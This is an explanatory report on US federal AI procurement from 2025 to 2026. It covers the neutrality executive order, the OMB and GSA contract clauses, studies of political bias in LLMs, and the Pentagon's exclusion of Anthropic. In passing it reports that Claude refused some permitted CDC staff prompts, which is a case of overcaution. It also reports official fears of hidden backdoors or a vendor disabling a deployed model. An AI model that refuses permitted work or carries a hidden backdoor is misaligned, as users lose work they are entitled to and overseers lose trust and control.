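Truth-seeking means a model answers requests for facts or analysis truthfully, prioritizes accuracy and objectivity, and states uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about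 them.

The order covers models that produce "natural-language responses", even though two of the three examples Trump gave to justify it concerned pictures. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, apparently a reference to Google's Gemini in 2024, and another had refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people. The order leaves agencies to decide whether the principles apply to image generators and other AI, using factors that the White House would supply.

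Each new LLM contract must include the principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke it and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor pays the "decommissioning costs", presumably the cost of taking the model out of the agency's systems. The order gives no figure for these costs. They might be trivial for a chatbot that staff open in a browser, but replacing a model inside a benefits-processing system could cost more than the model did.

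Trump cited no particular statute for the order, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". In practice, it depends on agencies' existing purchasing powers and on the Procurement Act of 1949. The order is fairly secure legally because it sets rules for a product the government buys.

### What the White House told agencies to do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the president, had already issued two general memoranda on AI in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, covers agencies' use of AI and requires impact assessments for the riskiest uses. M-25-22 covers purchasing and directs agencies to favour American products, avoid dependence on one vendor and prevent developers from training commercial models on non-public government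 data without consent. The White House (2025) presented both as ways to cut bureaucracy and update procurement.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on neutrality on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), he required agencies to ask every LLM vendor for four things:

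- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored in tests;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough.

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask for system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the methods and results of any bias tests. It can ask what training took place abroad and whether the developer modified the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include US states. But agencies should avoid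 demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data where they can.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures and give their staff a process for reporting biased answers. They had to add the terms to every new LLM contract immediately and, "to the extent practicable", to existing contracts before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. Models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence are also exempt, but the agency should still check them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

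A biased answer does not automatically breach the contract. Vought advised agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they could terminate a vendor that refused to correct a problem they had identified. The word "material" also matters under the False Claims Act, which makes a contractor liable for up to three times the government's loss if it knowingly makes a false statement that matters to payment. A vendor that provides accurate documents and responds to complaints faces little risk, but one that misrepresents its bias tests might owe these damages as well as lose the contract.

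Hickok (2026) objected that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. An agency could meet OMB's minimum requirements without running any tests of its own.

### The March 2026 draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other agencies buy from, sought much more in a draft clause it released in March 2026. The clause, number 552.239-7001 in GSA's acquisition regulation, is for the Multiple Award Schedule, the agency's main catalogue of such contracts. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define the obligations of contractors that supply AI to the government, and noted that it followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

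GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) included a licence that would have given the government the right to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The Pentagon had just demanded a similar term from Anthropic. The draft would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an output or conduct an analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it would have taken precedence over a developer's usage policy if the two conflicted.

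GSA added that the ban on refusals should not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. This is a large exception. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, which builds the refusals into its weights, but they can also write a system prompt that forbids a topic or run a separate filter that blocks questions before the model sees them. The draft would have required a vendor to remove the prompt or the filter, but not the trained refusals. Two products that refused the same question could therefore have been treated differently under the rule because of how they were built.

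GSA would have allowed only "American AI Systems" and banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. M-25-22 had only asked agencies to favour American AI. The ban would have covered many products, because American developers routinely use open-source software with foreign contributors. Contractors would also have had to disclose whether they had configured a system to comply with a foreign, state or commercial framework, such as the European Union's AI Act.

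The draft gave the government ownership of everything its staff typed into a system, everything the system produced in reply and any version customised for the government. The vendor could not train models on this data or use it for advertising or business decisions. The vendor also had to keep the data separate from other customers', limit and log any human access, and delete everything when the contract ended. A careful bank or hospital might ask for similar terms, though few private customers could demand all of them.

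The vendor had 72 hours after a confirmed or suspected security incident to notify the government's cybersecurity agency and the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract. It then had to send daily updates until it resolved the incident, and to keep the evidence for at least 90 days. It had seven days to report a change that materially increased bias or weakened the model's safeguards. It also had to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days before it withdrew the old one.

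GSA also reserved the right to test systems at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. Secrecy helps prevent developers from training their models to pass the tests. But a vendor that failed could have lost its contract and owed decommissioning costs without learning which answers had counted against it.

### Industry comments and the clause now in force

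GSA published a new draft on June 17, 2026, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring compared the two versions in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA had narrowed the "any lawful Government purpose" licence to the work described in the contract and to the product's commercially available features. Vendors would have to "maximize" their use of models from American companies free of foreign control, but could include incidental foreign components that posed no security risk. They would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets.

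However, the neutrality duty became stricter. The March draft asked for "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. The June draft dropped this qualification, so the contractor had to ensure that the model complied (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The requirements also extended through the whole supply chain, to developers that might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

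More than 75 comments followed, many of them critical. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that a coalition of contractors said its members could not guarantee the neutrality of models they did not make. Palantir, which sells data platforms to the government and runs them on other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for those models. It also argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and should withdraw this one. Nvidia objected on behalf of developers that a company that publishes an open model may never see any government data, so it cannot comply with rules on handling that data. BSA, a software industry group, said the neutrality principles were infeasible to implement. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a contractors' association, was milder,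 welcoming the narrower licence but asking GSA to phase the clause in.

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulation that it can use in a whole category of contracts before completing formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers could use it immediately, and it took effect on October 19. The versions differ most on these points:

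| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any contract for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products | LLM products the government buys, including document and productivity tools |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | A duty to ensure that the model follows both; no mention of DEI | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
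| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves the problem | Until the vendor resolves the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

On a $2 million order, the vendor would now owe at most $500,000 for decommissioning.

GSA kept the truth-seeking principle nearly word for word and dropped most of the neutrality principle, including the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the changes in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) and said they showed how unworkable the requirement was. But GSA cannot repeal an executive order, so agencies must still follow Trump's instruction to put both principles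 in every LLM contract. The clause also still requires vendors to provide documents on the principles when asked. An agency that wants the stricter wording can presumably add it to its own orders.

The flow-down rules also changed, so vendors now have to pass the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data. They do not have to pass on the foreign-control terms for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exemption does not cover the many open-weight models whose developers keep their training data private.

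Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause may also influence private contracts. Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) recommended that private buyers adopt two of its terms, notice before a model changes and time to test the replacement, but warned that these buyers lack GSA's bargaining power.

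### A contested question

Suppose a federal employee asks an agency's chatbot whether it is fair for employers to consider race to make their workforce more diverse. One model responds only that it does not take positions on such questions, while another answers yes and gives its reasons.

A model that declines to answer the employee's question probably complies with the 2025 order. The order's truth-seeking requirement applies to requests for "factual information or analysis", and she asked for a moral judgement. Refusing would be much harder to defend if she had asked what studies have found about the effects of diversity programmes. The model must also be consistent. If it declines this question but freely condemns racial preferences when someone asks about university admissions, it favours one side.

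Whether the model that answers yes complies with the order depends on where its answer came from. If the developer deliberately trained it to support diversity programmes, the order forbids this unless the user prompted the judgement or could readily discover it. The employee asked for an opinion, but not for that particular one. The developer can still comply by disclosing the judgement, which the order allows vendors to do through a published system prompt, specification or test results. If the answer came from the training data without anyone intending it, the ban on intentional judgements does not apply, but the general requirement of neutrality still does.

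So a developer could comply while selling an openly opinionated model, but a developer that tried and failed to remove all opinions from its model might be in breach. This makes some sense for a buyer that mainly wants to avoid hidden manipulation, but it is a strange result for an order meant to keep ideology out of government software.

GSA's March draft would have been stricter on both models. The refusal would have violated the ban on discretionary refusals if it came from a filter or system prompt that the developer had chosen. The yes, if the developer had deliberately trained the model to give it, would have violated the ban on partisan judgements, which omitted the order's exceptions for prompted and disclosed views. Almost the only safe response would have been to set out the main arguments on each side. The clause now in force is less strict, because the yes answered a request for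 an opinion and so is hard to call "unsolicited".

A third model that answers no is a harder case. Its answer is as much a position as a yes, so a neutrality test would have to count both. But the order lists "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological, and lists no corresponding ideas from the right. An official who followed these examples might flag only the model that answers yes.

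### How to measure political slant

Neither the order nor the GSA clause sets a passing score. OMB mentions one method, "prompt pairs", in which a tester gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the answers. Three studies from 2025 show what this and other methods can measure.

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans on how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. A short instruction to be neutral, with no retraining, made the models' answers more ambivalent, and people saw them as less slanted.

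OpenAI tested its own models in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, wording each topic in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model then graded the answers for faults such as stating personal political opinions, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower on bias than its predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. The share among political answers would be higher, because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, that share could be up to 1 per cent.

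For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. It asked each model, for example, to argue for the Democratic and then the Republican approach to the same issue, and had Claude judge whether the model answered both equally thoroughly and willingly. Claude rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic sold one of the models tested and also supplied the grader. The developers have since replaced all these models, so the ranking is a poor guide to what agencies buy today.

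The studies measure different things. A model that argued well for both parties on request would do well in Anthropic's test, but ordinary users might still find its unprompted answers left-wing. Perceived slant is an especially awkward basis for a contract because an accurate answer can displease one side. If a model correctly says that human activity is warming the climate, some users will see a political slant, but softening the answer to please them would violate the truth-seeking principle.

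An agency could reduce these problems by testing facts and values separately. For factual questions, it would check answers against reliable evidence, whatever the political effect. For disputed values, it would use prompt pairs, count refusals on each side and have people from both parties grade a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. It would also have to publish a threshold before the contract began, even if it kept the questions secret. The June draft's promise to explain a finding of non-compliance was a step in this direction, but a vendor still could not know in advance what score it needed.

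### The free-speech objection

A developer that trains a model to discuss race or sex in a certain way is arguably making an editorial choice, and the order disfavours some of those choices because of their viewpoint. Viewpoint discrimination is ordinarily among the hardest kinds of regulation to justify under the First Amendment. Vague terms add to the concern, because a vendor unsure of what they prohibit may avoid whole subjects. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She feared officials could use the phrase to reject content merely because they dislike it.

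The government replies that it is choosing a product. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but need not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A department that commissions a training manual can decide what the manual says about race, and the publisher can still print other books. It would be odd for the department to have less control over a chatbot that answers questions in its name.

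This reply is convincing as long as the government's version of the model is separate from everyone else's. A developer can make an agency's chatbot more neutral with a separate system prompt, which costs little and doesn't affect private customers. But the order covers how companies develop their models, and the clause now in force mentions training as well as configuration. Training a separate frontier model for the government would be extremely expensive, so a developer that had to change the training would probably change it for everyone. The condition would then start to resemble the funding rule that the Supreme Court rejected in the HIV/AIDS case, where the government tried to control speech outside the programme it was paying for.

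The phrase "reasonable efforts" makes this outcome less likely, because a vendor can argue that a system prompt is sufficient. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Will that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", though the final clause offered fewer opportunities to do so than the drafts.

No agency appears to have ended a contract over the neutrality rules, and no major developer has publicly said that it changed a model to comply with them. The GSA clause is less than two months old, which leaves little time for a complaint, a failed correction and a termination. Developers also had commercial reasons to reduce slant. Meta said in April 2025, three months before the order, that it was trying to correct a leftward lean in its Llama models. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests in the months after the order. The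 order may have encouraged them to publish, but the timing is weak evidence that it changed their models. Anthropic did lose federal business in 2026, but over its limits on military use.

### The national security memorandum

OMB's neutrality rules do not cover national security systems, but Trump gave the military and intelligence agencies their own instructions on June 5, 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum is much more about vendors' control over their products than about the political content of answers. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, agencies must guarantee, by contract or otherwise, that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval.

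Commanders have reason to want this rule, because a model that stops working during an operation could get people killed. The rule also makes a developer's usage policy much harder to enforce. If a developer learned that an agency was using its model in a way the policy forbids, it would need the government's permission to take the usual steps of suspending the account or blocking the requests. Even a routine update to a safety filter might need approval if it made the model refuse more often.

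NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to terminate agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). This test applies to the company's conduct, whereas the neutrality rules apply mainly to its product. Repeatedly refusing lawful military requests might count as such a pattern. If an agency also counted public criticism of the administration, the company could plausibly claim unconstitutional retaliation.

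The government can realistically threaten termination only if it has other suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says agencies should rapidly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors, which would leave each developer with less power to insist on its own terms. The memorandum also places some limits on the government. It prohibits agencies from using AI to censor speech or carry out unlawful surveillance, and it prohibits AI with built-in ideological bias. But a developer may object to uses the law allows, and Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over two such uses.

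## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded it from defence contracts as a supply-chain risk, which the government had never publicly done to an American company.

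### A contract with two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling that summer. The Pentagon's security agency had already cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and the company had built "Claude Gov", a version of its model for national security customers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists what the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Officials had not treated the policy's two remaining limits as a security risk.

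Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. The military runs Claude on a contractor's platform, where Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model stays the same until it is replaced by a new version, which the Pentagon tests before using. If an officer used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the model might refuse because of its training, but Anthropic would probably never find out.

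According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon first asked for different terms in September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on its in-house platform, GenAI.mil. It wanted an "all lawful purposes" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put such a term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

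Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

### Why Anthropic kept them

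In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of these records, but a model could combine them into detailed pictures of millions of people's lives at once. Since buying the data is legal, an "all lawful purposes" term would presumably allow this, and a promise to obey the law would not address Amodei's concern.

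His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was mainly about reliability. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he said today's models make too many mistakes for this and could put soldiers and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

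### Why the Pentagon wanted them gone

The Pentagon's main argument is that an elected president and the officials he appoints should decide how the military fights, within the legal limits set by Congress and the courts. On this view, a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that choice away from people whom voters can remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point in a post that MeriTalk quoted, saying that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

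The limits might also be hard to apply. If a human approves a patrol area and a drone then picks its own targets inside it, a commander may have only minutes to decide whether the weapon is fully autonomous, a question lawyers could argue about for weeks. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations. The company may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer could reasonably see such a call as giving a supplier a veto.

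A disagreement about a real operation made the dispute worse. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation while talking to a military software supplier. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 raid in Venezuela and the supplier as Palantir. The court record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, ethical or about Claude's ability to do the job. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. Even so, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted that the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

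Michael also gave technical reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later backed away from the claim about backdoors, because Anthropic has no access to a deployed model. It still argued, more narrowly, that Anthropic could build its own moral judgements into a new version before delivering it.

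This narrower argument has some basis. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and refusals have blocked government users more than once. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its staff's prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing might not catch a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in itself than comparable models.

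Anthropic stood out because it had said openly which uses it would not support. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to suspect the supplier of planning sabotage. As Anthropic's lawyers pointed out, a saboteur would more likely have signed the contract and kept quiet.

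### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

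The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before other customers' orders. Trump used it in 2020 to obtain ventilators for COVID-19 patients. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. The act also once gave the president a separate power to seize property. Truman had thought that power too cumbersome to use on the steel mills, and Congress let it lapse in 1953.

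Mortlock and colleagues thought the act might in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. But Commerce's regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, so it could have objected on both grounds. The government, which can change the regulations, could have replied that the act itself is broader. No court appears to have decided whether the government can use the act to force a developer to remove its restrictions.

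Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. A product can be both, since the more the military depends on it, the more it has to fear from a supplier that might withhold the next version. But the two remedies make little sense together, because the Defense Production Act would have kept Claude in military systems and an exclusion would remove it.

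On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. A new contract draft had arrived overnight, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it made "virtually no progress". The spokesperson said the draft was framed as a compromise but included wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards whenever it chose.

### The stop-use instruction and the two exclusions

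Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social, that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. He cited no statute in the post. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

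Some agencies complied within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the platform it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed the next week, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile sent Anthropic stop-work orders. None of these agencies had been in a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance or weapons.

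About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michael wrote his memorandum later, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received two exclusion letters the same day.

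One letter used section 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and command of forces. The other used section 4713, which covers information technology more widely. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, by early September.

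The long transition is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat of sabotage. Fortune (2026) reported that the military was using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran. The Pentagon might reply that removing the model overnight would have been more dangerous than keeping it for a few months. Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying Claude during the transition at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers.

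### How an exclusion reaches other companies

Few defence contractors buy Claude as a product to hand over to the Pentagon. More often, their staff use it to write code or summarise documents, or it runs inside software they bought from someone else. An exclusion reaches these uses through contract clauses. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) explained that section 3252 works through a clause requiring contractors to "mitigate supply chain risk". The law firm expected the section 4713 exclusion to work through a more detailed clause, under which a contractor must:

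- check the government's contracting website, SAM.gov, for new exclusion orders at least every three months;
- make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied the excluded company's products to the government or used them to perform the contract;
- report any such use within three business days;
- report within ten business days how it will correct the problem.

The prime contractor must pass this clause to all its subcontractors. Under a companion provision, by bidding for new work it certifies that it has made the inquiry and will not use the excluded supplier, except for any use it discloses. The contractor can ask for a waiver for a particular programme.

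For example, a shipbuilder might hire a design firm that uses a small software company's planning tool, which runs on Claude. The shipbuilder has never dealt with Anthropic, but it now has to ask the design firm about its use of Claude, and the design firm has to ask the software company. Each could keep using Claude for private customers if it can separate that work from its work for the Pentagon. Many companies would find it cheaper to stop using Claude altogether than to track which employee used it for which contract.

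The ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic in Hegseth's post of February 27 went much further. The formal letters did not repeat it:

| What a defence contractor does | Under the formal exclusions | Under Hegseth's post |
|---|---|---|
| Puts Claude in an intelligence or weapons system for the Pentagon | Barred | Barred |
| Uses Claude for other work on a Pentagon contract | Barred under section 4713 | Barred |
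| Uses Claude only for private customers | Allowed | Barred |
| Sells chips or cloud services to Anthropic | Allowed | Barred |

The measure in the last row could have put Anthropic out of business. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) cited Nvidia, which supplies both the military and Anthropic, as an example. Google and Amazon, which each own more than 10 per cent of Anthropic, also sell to the Pentagon.

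Trump's instruction also went beyond the statutes. Section 3252 gives the Pentagon no power over what other agencies buy, and the section 4713 letter covered only Pentagon purchases. An interagency council can extend exclusions across the government, but it has its own procedure, which Trump did not mention in his post.

On March 24 a government lawyer admitted in court that Hegseth's post had no legal effect. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the admission came 25 days late, according to S&P Global. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported that industry groups representing Google and Apple had asked Trump to reconsider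 because they feared the effects on other companies.

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the deadline, for the use of its models on classified networks. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under the contract, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. Yet OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

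The contract bars the system from controlling autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This forbids only what other rules already forbid. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

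OpenAI maintained that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded from the published wording that this appears to be wrong, in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* The contract gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in the sentence about testing weapons, but gives no date in the sentence about human control.

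The surveillance terms are stronger, at least since March 2, when OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States. The ban expressly covers personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's main example. Because it is limited to intentional use, it might not cover an analyst who collects Americans' data while looking for something else. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

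OpenAI relied at least as much on technical control. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps cleared employees involved, and can update its own safety filters, which check for forbidden uses. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract does not provide. But a weapon with a dependable data link could perhaps use a model in the cloud, so this obstacle is practical rather than absolute.

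The comparison is awkward for the Pentagon because it had accused Anthropic of wanting a veto, though Anthropic could not see or stop anything the military did with Claude. OpenAI says it can do both to some extent. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI had conceded the principle by accepting "all lawful purposes", so its filters should block only uses the contract forbids. Amodei did not believe OpenAI's safeguards would work, and called them "safety theater" in an internal message written that day, which the press published on March 4. He later apologised for the message's tone. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

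Much less is known about xAI and Google, neither of which appears to have published its contract terms. Fortune reported in February that xAI had also agreed to a Pentagon contract, and Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025. Hegseth's January order suggests that both contracts contain an "any lawful use" term or soon will, but they may also contain qualifications like OpenAI's.

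### The money at stake

If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15 per cent of the $17 billion in third-quarter revenue that the company reported in its November 2026 securities filing. Anthropic was smaller during the dispute, but $25 million is still only about 0.5 per cent of the roughly $4.7 billion in first-quarter revenue implied by its reported growth rates. Amodei said the company had already given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

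Losing the contract was therefore unlikely to change Anthropic's mind, which may be why Hegseth threatened more than that. The company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work was at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He estimated that the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions", after allowing for how likely each customer was to interpret the government's actions in the broadest way. A loss of $2 billion would be ten times the contract's $200 million ceiling.

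Rao made his predictions to support a request for an emergency injunction, so he had reason to estimate high. Anthropic's revenue has since grown far more than he feared it would shrink. But a court blocked the president's instruction and the section 3252 exclusion on March 26, so this growth does not show what would have happened if all the measures had stayed in force. Customers also had to consider that the government might take further measures. Before that ruling, Anthropic's lawyer had asked the government to promise not to retaliate again while the judge considered the case. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reported that the Justice Department's lawyer would not commit to anything.

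### Continued interest in Anthropic's models

The government soon wanted Anthropic's next model. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that it would give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, for defending software. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from that time indicating that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest of the department was supposed to be removing them.

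The Pentagon's fears may still have been sincere, since an agency might test a model's ability to find software flaws and not trust it in a weapons system. But the exclusion covered all of Anthropic's products across the Pentagon, with no exception for low-risk or defensive uses, which is hard to reconcile with the NSA's interest.

The Pentagon reviewed the section 4713 exclusion after giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and reaffirmed it in June. The government told the appeals court about the decision and asked it to rule on Anthropic's challenge anyway, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

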